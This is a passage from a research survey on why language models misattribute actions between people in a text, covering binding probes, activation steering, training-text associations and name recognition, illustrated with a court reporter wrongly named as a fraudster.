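In a crime story, either of two people could be the one who commits the act, and lists of people and drinks don't capture this. Denning and colleagues compared models' representations of 94 sentences with those of reworded versions, and found that the representations follow grammar more than who acts and who is acted on. In all four models, the activations for the original sentence were more similar to those for a version that swapped the two people than to those for a passive version with the same meaning. People who rated the sentences' similarity judged the passive version to be closer to the original.

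If the vectors that a search system compares have the same weakness, the system will rate "Weber accused Brandt" and "Brandt accused Weber" as very similar. Denning and colleagues did not test search systems, so this is a guess.

In a second experiment, they used 1,200 sentences in twelve constructions, including "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man." They trained a classifier to judge from the activations whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on constructions it had not seen. Its accuracy was usually below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used a single attention head in BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 79%. In that head, the verb directed more attention to the giver than to the receiver in most constructions. They examined attention heads only in BERT because their method needs a model in which words can attend to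 later words as well as earlier ones.

Results for newer models are more encouraging. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models on sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. The sentences used varied grammar, including passives and relative clauses. Probes identified who performed the action with 98% to 99% accuracy from the activations at the end of the sentence.

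However, these probes had seen the same pair of people during training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance, which they attributed to the probe's set-up. Accuracy at the word for the person was 59% in the Qwen model. The probes may therefore have learned to recognize "the doctor did it" in the activations rather than a signal for "this person did it" that works for anyone. Denning and colleagues tested their classifier on unfamiliar constructions, so the two studies' results, 60% and 98%, conflict less than they appear to.

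Dawlah and colleagues also measured whether the models favoured the right person when asked questions such as "Who treated someone?" Qwen3.6-27B did so 79% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 88% and Gemma-3-27B-IT 99%. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the best guide to what a user would encounter, because it was the only one of the three further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. However, the sentences were short and mentioned only two people.

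### How binding emerges in training

Developers don't program these mechanisms into a model. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when such mechanisms develop. In the main task, a network saw an example of the pattern ABA or ABB ("cup, key, key") and had to complete a new example in the same way. The tokens were arbitrary, so the network needed to represent the pattern separately from them. To check whether it did, Li and Webb altered its activations to represent the other pattern and counted how often its answer switched to match.

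Whether the answer flipped depended on the variety of the training data. It almost never flipped after training on 200 distinct examples and always flipped after 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it flipped 5% of the time in networks that had learned ABA and ABB, but 95% in networks that had learned ten longer patterns. Some networks with small vocabularies first learned to answer correctly without representing the pattern, and developed the abstract mechanism only after much longer training.

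The network's design mattered far less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mechanism still appeared. It even appeared in a simpler network with no attention.

The next experiment tested binding with sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the right answer is "tall". The networks developed tags like those that Feng and Steinhardt described, and altering the tags flipped every answer. When each token could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, altering the tags flipped 44% of answers.

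In the pattern task, fixed roles also led to wrong answers. Some networks were trained on a small vocabulary in which each token appeared only as an A or only as a B. They did well on familiar examples but failed when the test reversed the roles, because they had learned where each token usually goes. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test.

Ordinary text has similar patterns. It mostly presents prisoners as people who committed crimes and judges as people who sentenced them. A model that relied on such patterns could misread a story in which a prisoner reports a corrupt judge, and whistleblowers and informants often have unusual roles in the stories they tell. But commercial models learn from far more varied text than these networks did, and based on Li and Webb's evidence, that variety should help them follow what a particular text says.

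### From lists to reported speech

The binding experiments, including recent ones, mostly use texts that give one fact about each person, always in the same form. For example, *Legible Failures* (2026) pairs eight nouns with eight action words in each text, in the form "entity: obligation", and adds 64 random tokens. The model then has to give the action paired with one of the nouns.

In a news sentence such as "Weber reported that Brandt defrauded widows", the describer is the subject of the main verb and the culprit is in a subordinate clause. Both people are connected to the fraud, so the model has to represent how each person is connected to it, not just that they are.

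*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a mechanism that might do this. It reports that models represent facts in something like a grid, where each cell is identified by one number for the entity and another for the relation, and that moving the activations from one cell to another changes the attribute the model gives. In such a grid, "Weber, reported" and "Brandt, committed" could occupy different cells. Exchanging tags in sentences like Weber's, as Feng and Steinhardt did in theirs, would show whether the model keeps the two links apart, but none of the binding studies described here did so.

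Reported speech also puts the most important information in a subordinate clause. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) presents software that splits long sentences into short ones. Given a sentence in which Obama announced that he would resign his Senate seat, the software labels the resignation as core and the announcement as context. This works for most purposes, but a later program that kept only the core of Weber's sentence would reduce her report to the statement that Brandt defrauded widows, which omits Weber but does not blame her.

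In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave 31 models sentences with difficult grammar and asked a simple question about each. The table shows results for three of the seven constructions, with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting.

| Sentence | Question | GPT-5 | Llama-90B | Gemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
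| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | 100% | 93% | 35% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | 98% | 88% | 35% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | 45% | 29% | 37% |

The banker sentence is the most relevant because a model that gets it wrong attributes one person's act to another person in the same sentence. GPT-4.1 and o3, two other OpenAI models, also scored 100% on this construction. An embedded clause alone is therefore unlikely to make a strong model blame the wrong person, although it could make a small model do so.

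The sentence about the policeman looks closer to journalism, because reporters often leave out "that", as in "Weber reported Brandt had defrauded widows." GPT-5's score on this construction rose by 47 points when it used more reasoning. Even a misreading is fairly harmless here, because a reader who stops at "Brandt" thinks Weber reported Brandt, perhaps to the police, and still sees Brandt as the suspect.

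Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, tested language models on reported speech using FactBank, a collection of news text in which experts have marked who presents each event as true. One of their examples is "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer vouches that the company said this, but only the company vouches that it is phasing out the routers. A model had to list each event, the source that vouches for it and how certain the source is. Murzaku and Rambow scored the lists with F1, which falls when a model includes wrong items or misses right ones.

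The best F1 score was 78.9% for what the writer vouches for and only 25.3% for what the people and companies in the text vouch for. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, got the second score. Its largest group of errors was wrong sources (123 of 326), and it often named the writer instead of the person or company the writer was quoting.

The score is low partly because the test was strict, counting an item as correct only if the event, source and degree of certainty were all right. In 150 of the errors, the model had missed an event or wrongly included one. Later models may also do better. More importantly, FactBank records who vouches for an event, whereas a describer error is a mistake about who carried it out. A model could credit Weber's accusation to the newspaper that quoted her and still correctly name Brandt as the man accused of fraud.

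## Wrong answers when the model holds the right one

A model that wrongly names Anna Weber as the fraudster may have failed to link the fraud to Karl Brandt, or it may have made that link and not used it in its answer. The remedy depends on which happened. If the model didn't make the link, someone has to give it the information again, perhaps more clearly. If it did, software with access to the activations might recover the right name before a user sees the wrong one. To tell the two cases apart, researchers read who did what from the activations and compare the result with the model's answer.

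### Reading statements from activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a method that converts activations into short statements about the people in a text. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It has three steps:

1. Find the names and attributes. One probe looks for names at every token, and others look for occupations, countries and foods. Each probe has a reference vector for every word on its list. It reports the word whose vector best matches the activations, or nothing if no match is close enough.
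2. Measure how well each attribute matches each name. This score uses only a small part of the activations, the binding subspace, which contains the matching tags (binding IDs) that mark a pair.
3. Join each attribute to the name it matches best, and output the statement.

The hard part was finding the binding subspace. The researchers started with texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." They altered the activations until John's tag was the same as Mary's and Spain's was the same as Singapore's, which left the model guessing between the two countries. Then they nudged a name's activations in one direction and a country's in another, and measured whether the model became more likely to give the right country. Only nudges in matching directions should restore the link. By calculating how the effect of one nudge depended on the other, they narrowed the model's 5,120 dimensions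 down to 50. The match between the tokens s and t is then

d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

where z_s and z_t are the activations at the two tokens, U holds the 50 directions and S holds a weight for each direction. The score is high if the two tokens have similar values in the directions that matter most. Exchanging only these 50 dimensions between two people made the model exchange their countries in its answers, so the model does use this part of its activations to connect people with facts.

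Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people and tested them on short stories containing the same kinds of facts. The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained further to follow instructions. The researchers scored the overlap between the decoded statements and the correct ones, with 1 for a perfect match. The probes scored 0.90 on the stories, and the model's own answers scored 0.98. On Spanish translations of the stories, both scored 0.78. The probes had no advantage under these ordinary conditions, but they did much better than the model's answers when a misleading prompt or fine-tuning pushed the model to answer wrongly.

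The gender bias test is closer to the problem of false accusations, because nobody told the model to give a wrong answer. Each of 400 texts gave two people's occupations and countries, then the gender of the person living in each country. A text might say that the CEO lives in Canada and that the person living in Canada is female. The researchers asked the model for the CEO's gender and separately checked whether the activations for "CEO" matched "female" better than "male".

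Both methods were less accurate when the text contradicted a stereotype, but the probe was significantly less biased than the model's answers. The abstract's claim that the decoded statements "remain faithful" is a little too strong. Feng and colleagues interpret the results to mean that bias affects the model twice, first when it links a person to a gender and again when it uses that link to answer. A probe can avoid only the second effect. If a model's expectations about prisoners led it to link a crime to the prisoner who reported it, the probe would read out the same false accusation.

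Word order also caused errors. Some of Feng and colleagues' texts introduced Alice and then Bob, but gave Bob's country first, referring to him as "the latter" and to Alice as "the former". The probes got both countries right in only 44% of these texts. In most of the failures, they assigned both countries to one person, and requiring a different person for each country raised the figure to 76%. The model itself had difficulty with "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France." When asked for the names in the text, it tended to give "Alice" twice. Extra description did not cause this difficulty, as in "Alice, a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants, lives in Germany." Both constructions are common in news reports.

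### How often the right answer is recoverable

The gender test shows that a model's answers can be worse than the links behind them, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers have a correct link behind them. *Legible Failures* measured this. It calls an error legible if a probe can read the right answer from the model's activations.

The study tested 16 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion weights, on the lists of eight nouns and eight action words described earlier. The pairs were random and changed in every trial, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. For each run, the researchers trained a probe on 200 trials, used another 200 to choose which layer to read, and tested the probe on a final 200.

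Two of the models made too few errors to analyse. Across the other 14, the probe found the right action in an average of 32% of the trials that the model got wrong. Guessing among the eight actions would give 12.5%, so the probe beat guessing by 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). The results ranged from 8% for Pythia-410M to 65% for OPT-1.3B, and the probe recovered more than half of the errors in only four models. Where the probe failed too, the link may have been missing, or the activations may have represented it in a form that this simple kind of probe cannot read.

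A probe might score above the baseline just by detecting which actions were on the list or which came last. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's answer changed with the noun, and the probe beat the same baseline by an average of 0.371.

Legible errors were more common in the more accurate models. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 97.9% correctly, or about four errors in 200 trials. Instruction training also seems to help, since OLMo-2-7B scored 69% and its instruction-trained version 94%. Today's leading models are far more capable than any of these, so they should rarely fail at a list of eight pairs.

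There is some evidence that newer models, tested on more natural sentences, hold information they don't use in their answers. In the doctor-and-nurse experiments by Dawlah and colleagues, probes on Qwen3.6-27B's activations identified who did what far more reliably than the model's answers did, although the probes had been trained on the same pairs of people they were tested on.

Even a perfect probe would not establish where the model went wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a follow-up to *Legible Failures* by two of the same researchers, makes this point with an example that I adapt here to Weber and Brandt. Suppose a model gives Weber a score of 0 whatever the text says. It gives Brandt −1 if the text says that he did it and −2 if the text says that Weber did. Weber always has the higher score, so the model always names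 her, even though Brandt's score alone shows whom the text blames. The information reaches the final scores, and the error comes from how the model compares them.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether real models resemble this example by training one classifier on the activations just before the output and another on the scores of the 25 possible answers. On 193 errors by Pythia-1.4B, the classifier trained on activations found the right answer 14% of the time and the one trained on scores 18%. A finer comparison found no clear difference. The test was small, with only 20 training examples per answer, but its results don't support the idea that the model discards the right link at the last step.

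### Detecting the errors

Disagreement between a probe and a model about who committed a crime could serve as a warning. *Legible Failures* turned this into a score equal to the probe's confidence in its own answer, with a minus sign if the model gave a different one. If a probe read "Brandt" with a confidence of 0.9 and the model answered "Weber", the score would be −0.9.

The study evaluated this score with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The disagreement score beat the model's own confidence by an average of 0.079, so it would rank about eight more of every 100 pairs correctly. The probe's confidence alone gave no measurable improvement, which makes sense because a probe can be confidently right about a question the model gets wrong.

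Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, did almost as well without a probe. The disagreement score beat it by only 0.025, and the confidence interval (−0.025 to 0.078) includes zero. On two other tasks, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also found modest gains, of 0.002 to 0.060, from adding activations to output signals. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit from output probabilities, which are much easier to obtain than activations.

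A detector's accuracy also depends on which part of the activations it reads. Other researchers have proposed monitoring a small part, the "workspace", that software can translate into words. Dawlah and colleagues found that probes limited to the workspace identified the person who acted only 57% to 59% of the time. Probes on a random part of the same size did slightly better, and probes on the full activations were almost always right. A workspace monitor might therefore list "Weber", "Brandt", "report" and "fraud" without indicating who committed the fraud.

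### Changing the answer

The probe's reading can also be used to change the model's answer. When the probe and the model disagreed, *Legible Failures* shifted the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's:

new h = h + 0.5 × ‖h‖ × unit(μ_probe − μ_answer)

Here h is the vector of activations at the end of the question, ‖h‖ is its length, and each μ is the average vector for one action. "Unit" rescales the difference between the two averages to length 1. The method never uses the correct answer. These trials had six pairs and 256 tokens of filler resembling computer code.

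Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.066 to 0.280). Shifts of the same size in random directions corrected far fewer errors. Results varied widely between models, however, and the method also turned between 3% and 36% of the correct answers into wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
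|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 6% |

This kind of repair is a poor choice for an accurate model such as Qwen2.5-14B. In 1,000 answers, the model would make about 110 errors. The method would correct about 57 of them but spoil about 53 of the 890 correct answers, leaving almost no net gain. If the answers were about crimes, about 53 people would be newly accused because of the repair. Using disagreement to withhold an answer or send it for checking would avoid this harm.

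The errors came from the probe, since always shifting the activations towards the correct answer didn't make any right answers wrong. But even that shift corrected only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's errors, so the altered layer seems to have had little effect on that model's answers.

A simpler fix is to add the probe's reading to the prompt as text before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points across six models, but lowered the instruction-trained OLMo model's accuracy by 5.3 points, from 94%.

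Both detection and repair need updating as a model changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through further training on computer code and found that the accuracy of a probe trained at the start fell from 86% to 71%. When probes were retrained at each stage, accuracy fell only to 79%. A company that updates its chatbot would have to retrain its detector or at least test it again.

### Longer lists and lost links

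A news article may name far more people than the two in most binding experiments. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested twelve models of up to 3 billion weights on lists of up to 64 pairs. With a single pair, eleven of the models were right more than 90% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually as the lists got longer.

Their main measure, K50, is the number of pairs at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its single-pair level to chance. It grew with the number of weights, N, roughly as

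K50 = c × N^0.82

where c is a constant, so doubling a model's size would raise K50 by about 77%. A cruder measurement of 29 models, up to 12 billion weights, shows that size is not the whole explanation. The halfway point came at a median of three pairs for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 pairs for newer ones. Within the older Pythia family, it stayed between three and six even as the models grew 29-fold.

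Unrelated text lowered accuracy in eight models given eight pairs, from a range of 27% to 96% when the question came straight after the list to a range of 10% to 31% with 256 tokens of filler in between. A pair's position in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, but the wrong answer came from a neighbouring pair no more often than expected by chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described blurring between neighbours, and the results may differ because of the filler. It is therefore uncertain whether a model that mixes up cases would tend to attribute an offence to the defendant in the next case.

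These curves can't reveal whether the models lost the links or failed to use them. Ravulapalli and Chadha demonstrate this with a simple formula for accuracy:

p = b + (1 − b) × s × a

Here b is the chance of guessing correctly, s is the probability that the model retains the link, and a is the probability that it uses a link it has retained. With 25 possible answers, b is 0.04, and accuracy is 52% both for a model that retains half the links and uses all of those (s = 0.5, a = 1) and for a model that retains every link and uses half of them (s = 1, a = 0.5). The two models' accuracies are equal at every list length, so accuracy data alone cannot separate the two explanations. The ambiguity remains even if real models don't have two such distinct stages.

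Accuracy on single questions also doesn't determine how often a whole summary is right. Suppose a model is right about each of ten people in an article 95% of the time. It gets all ten right 95% of the time if its errors always occur together, but only 50% of the time if they never overlap. A summary of a large fraud trial could therefore contain a false accusation much more often than the model errs on single questions.

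### From word lists to accusations

When a model attributes wrongdoing to the wrong real person, it may still have read the article correctly. A developer investigating the error should check whether the model's activations link the wrongdoing to the right person before concluding that the model cannot follow the text.

The experiments do not show how often false accusations arise this way. Each noun in *Legible Failures* has exactly one action, and the list includes no describers or bystanders. A probe that detects only a connection between a person and an action could match the fraud in Weber's sentence to either her or Brandt and still be reading the activations correctly.

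Propositional probes have the same limitation. They infer the relation from the type of attribute, so an occupation always produces WorksAs and a country always produces LivesIn. No such rule works for fraud, because a person can commit, report, investigate or suffer from it. Step three also joins each attribute to only one name. To catch a describer error, the probes would have to produce both Reported(Weber, fraud) and Committed(Brandt, fraud), which would require reading the relation itself from the activations.

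The suspect in a criminal case can also change, as when police suspect Jonas Thiel on Monday, clear him on Tuesday and charge Brandt on Wednesday. *Legible Failures* tested lists in which a later instruction replaced an earlier pair, and the probe did little better than guessing when the model answered wrongly. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found something similar in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. After a text described objects moving between boxes, the model's activations at the end of the text did not consistently represent what each box contained. If a model blames Thiel after reading that the police cleared him, its activations may not contain an up-to-date link for a probe to recover.

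All of these tests also include the relevant facts in the prompt, so they do not cover answers a model gives from parametric memory alone.

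## How training text ties a reporter's name to crimes

A model that answers only from what it learned in training could present the reporter Anna Weber as a criminal because her byline appears on crime stories, even though none of them accuses her. The risk depends on how strongly the training text links her name to crime and on whether the model also learns that she is a reporter.

### Equal associations, different roles

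Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x) is the share of documents that contain a name, p(y) is the share that concern crime, and p(x, y) is the share that do both. A score of 0 means that the name appears in documents about crime as often as chance predicts. Each additional bit doubles the ratio of p(x, y) to p(x)p(y).

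Take an invented collection of a million documents, of which 10,000 concern crime. Weber's name appears in 200 documents, 190 of them on crime:

PMI = log₂ [0.00019 / (0.0002 × 0.01)] = log₂ 95 ≈ 6.6 bits

Karl Brandt, the defendant, appears only in one report of his trial:

PMI = log₂ [0.000001 / (0.000001 × 0.01)] = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

| Person | Documents with the name | Of these, on crime | PMI with crime |
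|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Weber, court reporter | 200 | 190 | 6.6 bits |
| Karl Brandt, defendant | 1 | 1 | 6.6 bits |
| Jonas Thiel, defence lawyer | 40 | 38 | 6.6 bits |
| A sports reporter | 200 | 2 | 0 bits |

The reporter, the defendant and the lawyer get the same score because PMI counts only whether a name appears. The score would stay the same if Weber and Brandt exchanged roles in every article. A larger collection would only make the estimate of that score more precise. To tell the reporter from the defendant, a model has to learn from the wording that the name after "By" belongs to the writer and the name before "defrauded" belongs to the accused, and then retain the role along with the name.

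The associations are equally strong, but the training text contains 190 examples of Weber's name with crime and only one of Brandt's. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six stages in the training of OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that a fact's frequency in that text strongly predicted whether the model recalled it, a pattern that emerged early in training. If bylines work the same way, a model could firmly link Weber to crime and retain nothing about Brandt.

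Training a language model to predict the next token rewards it for learning regularities similar to those PMI measures, though the model doesn't calculate PMI. After "By Anna Weber", the word "court" is more likely than "tulip", so the association is correct about the text. It becomes an accusation only when the model uses it to answer a question about what Weber has done.

Many other people could acquire such an association. *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles* (2024) ran a classifier over 90,000 news articles and counted an average of 7.5 sources in each, though the classifier was only about 74% accurate and the articles were not specifically about crime. Before training *SwissBERT* (2023), a model for Switzerland's languages, its developers deleted the names of authors and photographers from news articles wherever the mark-up identified them. Weber's name could still get through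 such a filter in unmarked bylines, on author pages and in other people's mentions of her work.

### Learning the words without the relation

A model may learn to associate two names without learning how they are related. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimated how much different features of the training text influenced the answers of BERT and similar small models. In BERT-base, co-occurrence of the subject and the answer had an average effect of 18.5, compared with 3.0 for an exact match with the training text. In RoBERTa, a similar model, co-occurrence of the subject and the answer had a smaller effect (5.8) than co-occurrence of the question's wording and the answer (16.6). For an accusation, the subject might be "Weber" and the wording "was convicted of", and either could make "fraud" more likely.

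Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested larger models on facts that could not have been in their original training. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for some animal, and fine-tuned models on one of two kinds of text. Narrative text stated each fact outright in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." Referencing text only implied it. For example, a passage might describe Copperton as green, two other cities as red and blue, and the capital of Andoria as green. All three cities then appear equally often with Andoria, so co-occurrence can't identify the capital.

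Two ratios tested what the models had learned:

- comparison ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | the same words)
- negation ratio = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. After narrative training, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio stayed close to 1, so the models gave Copperton about the same probability whether the sentence affirmed or denied that it was the capital. After referencing training, both ratios were high.

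The narrative models answered simple questions perfectly, so a test with only simple questions would miss the problem. They did much worse on multiple-choice questions and on questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

| Model | Training text | Simple question | Multiple choice | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | Narrative | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
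| LLaMA 3 8B | Referencing | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | Narrative | 100% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | Referencing | 97.5% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Narrative | 100% | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Referencing | 95.0% | 98.8% | 81.2% |

The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the small ones after narrative training. When the researchers undid the fine-tuning a few layers at a time, they found that simple answers learned from narrative text depended mostly on the middle layers, whereas multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. A model may therefore store an association and a relation in different places and use either to answer.

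An equivalent test for Weber would compare p("fraud" | "Anna Weber committed") with p("fraud" | "Anna Weber reported on"). If a model has learned her role, the first probability should be much lower. We can't predict the result from the Andoria experiment, because fine-tuning on 20 invented countries is a poor imitation of pre-training. Common facts appear in many forms in pre-training, although bylines hardly vary.

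### Names that inherit a reputation

Language models can also associate a name with the tone of the text around it. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) showed this for given names in GPT-2 and other models of that time. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a probability of 99.0%. Even after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", it gave "Trump" 34.1%.

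They then generated 50 continuations of "[Name] is a" for Donald and each of the other common names, and used software to score how negative each continuation was. Donald's averaged 0.546 in the largest GPT-2 model, compared with 0.331 across all the names. Famous namesakes can't explain every result, since Alice's averaged 0.620.

Names affected models' reading comprehension too. Shwartz and her co-authors wrote 26 question templates about two people and swapped the names. RoBERTa-large changed its answer 9.8% of the time on average, but 34.6% of the time when one of the names was Hillary. After additional training on another reading-comprehension dataset, the figures fell to 7.7% and 17.1%.

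Giving an ordinary Donald a politician's reputation is closer to confusing two people who share a name than to blaming someone for what they described, and these models are tiny by today's standards. No one seems to have directly replicated the result on current chatbots. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) provides newer evidence on the underlying step from association to judgement. It measured how strongly a model's next-word probabilities linked each of 399 words to pleasant or unpleasant words, and found a correlation of 0.73 with the model's own ratings of the words' pleasantness. Most of the words were not about people, so the result doesn't establish that a reporter's name becomes unpleasant by appearing in crime stories.

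### Frequent patterns that displace rarer ones

Even a model that has learned what Weber does may not use that fact, because a more common pattern can override it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They found that models combine facts into falsehoods even when every statement in their training text is true. For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chatbot named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because "machine learning" had outweighed "African".

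Several of the same researchers measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch on artificial statements that shared most of their tokens but differed in one detail. With one detail the right answer was A, and with the other it was B. A appeared more often than B by a ratio P, which they varied from 2:1 to 100:1. Their error measure was

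R = p(A when the detail calls for B) / p(A when A is right)

and it rose with the logarithm of the ratio:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also rose with the logarithm of the model's size, and with the length of the whole prompt relative to the deciding detail. The formulas, fitted to the artificial data, predicted error rates in fine-tuned models on ordinary-language tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%.

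Crime reporting may create this kind of imbalance. Court reports are full of short descriptions of people, mostly defendants, that give an age, a town, a charge and a plea. Reporters seldom describe themselves. A model describing someone it associates with crime therefore has many examples in which that person is the accused and few in which the person wrote the story. The words "court reporter" in a question would be the only detail indicating the rarer case, and a question with only a name and a town lacks that detail. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments did not involve reporters or defendants.

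The same paper measures how much a detail influences the answer by removing it from the prompt X to make a shorter prompt X′, then computing log [p(y | X) / p(y | X′)] for each likely next token y. If removing "court reporter" from "Who is the court reporter Anna Weber?" hardly changes the probabilities, her profession has little influence on the answer. The researchers used this comparison to strengthen the influence of neglected details, which raised a Llama 2 chatbot's accuracy on their own test from 20.8% to 46.8%.

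Newer models still make such errors, at very different rates. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They put 2,925 of these questions to eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, with web search off. When the models had only the two names to choose from, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so ignorance can't explain all of them. The lowest error rate also shows that a model can avoid most of them.

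Hu and colleagues offer a mathematical account in which the odds of the wrong answer depend on how often the competing associations occurred in training. They assume that once the prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of it doesn't make the model favor either one. This assumption largely ensures that the model picks the more frequent candidate. They acknowledge that it can fail if the candidates appeared together in training and the model learned to distinguish them. A reporter and a defendant appear together in the reporter's own article, so the account may not apply to describer errors.

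### Recognising a name

A chatbot doesn't accuse anyone when it declines to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signals that lead a model to answer or decline. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed each one as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into many distinct signals, and found one signal active mostly for known names and another active mostly for unknown ones.

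Strengthening the unknown-name signal made a small Gemma chatbot decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name signal made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found that these signals have much less influence at their normal strength than under strong artificial stimulation. Strongly stimulating the unknown-name signal raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%, but setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). This weakens a possible explanation of describer errors based on the signals, in which hundreds of bylines make Weber's name familiar, familiarity stops the model from declining, and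 the model fills the gap in her biography with crime.

They also swapped the signals' values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Copying the unknown-name signal into the question about a known name reproduced 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined to answer, and copying the known-name signal reproduced 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. A broader measure of familiarity in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing it from the activations eliminated only 7%. The model may compensate through other components, so what determines whether it answers remains uncertain.

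A model's familiarity with a name is also different from reliable knowledge about the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. The models' activations separated famous names from obscure real ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, but familiarity and factual reliability changed differently as the models grew. If a court reporter has a familiar byline but no published biography, a model could register the name as familiar and still get facts about the reporter wrong.

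In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of invented names. A model can therefore produce a confident false biography without hundreds of bylines under that name in its training text.

It is also unclear how much a model learns about a reporter from a byline. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things. They scored each person or thing by the share of models that gave a specific, correct fact beyond those in the question. Ordinary working researchers averaged 0.40, but people in the long author list of the GPT-5 system card averaged 0.09, and those on the DeepSeek-V3 report averaged 0.10. A byline is more prominent than a place in a long list, but it also gives almost no information about the person. The score can't be used to detect false accusations,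 because a refusal and a biography of the wrong person both count as zero.

Li and Shi also found that models usually mentioned a tool when asked about its maker, but often left out the maker when asked about the tool. If reporting works the same way, a model asked "Who is Anna Weber?" would mention the trials she covered, but a model asked "Who defrauded widows?" would seldom mention Weber. Models answering from memory should then attribute crimes to the reporter mostly when someone asks about the reporter by name.

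Models' answers about how well they know someone are a poor guide to what they can recall. Li and Shi had models choose which of two names they recognised better. Each model's choices correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the names were known across the whole group of models, but had almost no relation to what that model could recall.

### Training on bylines

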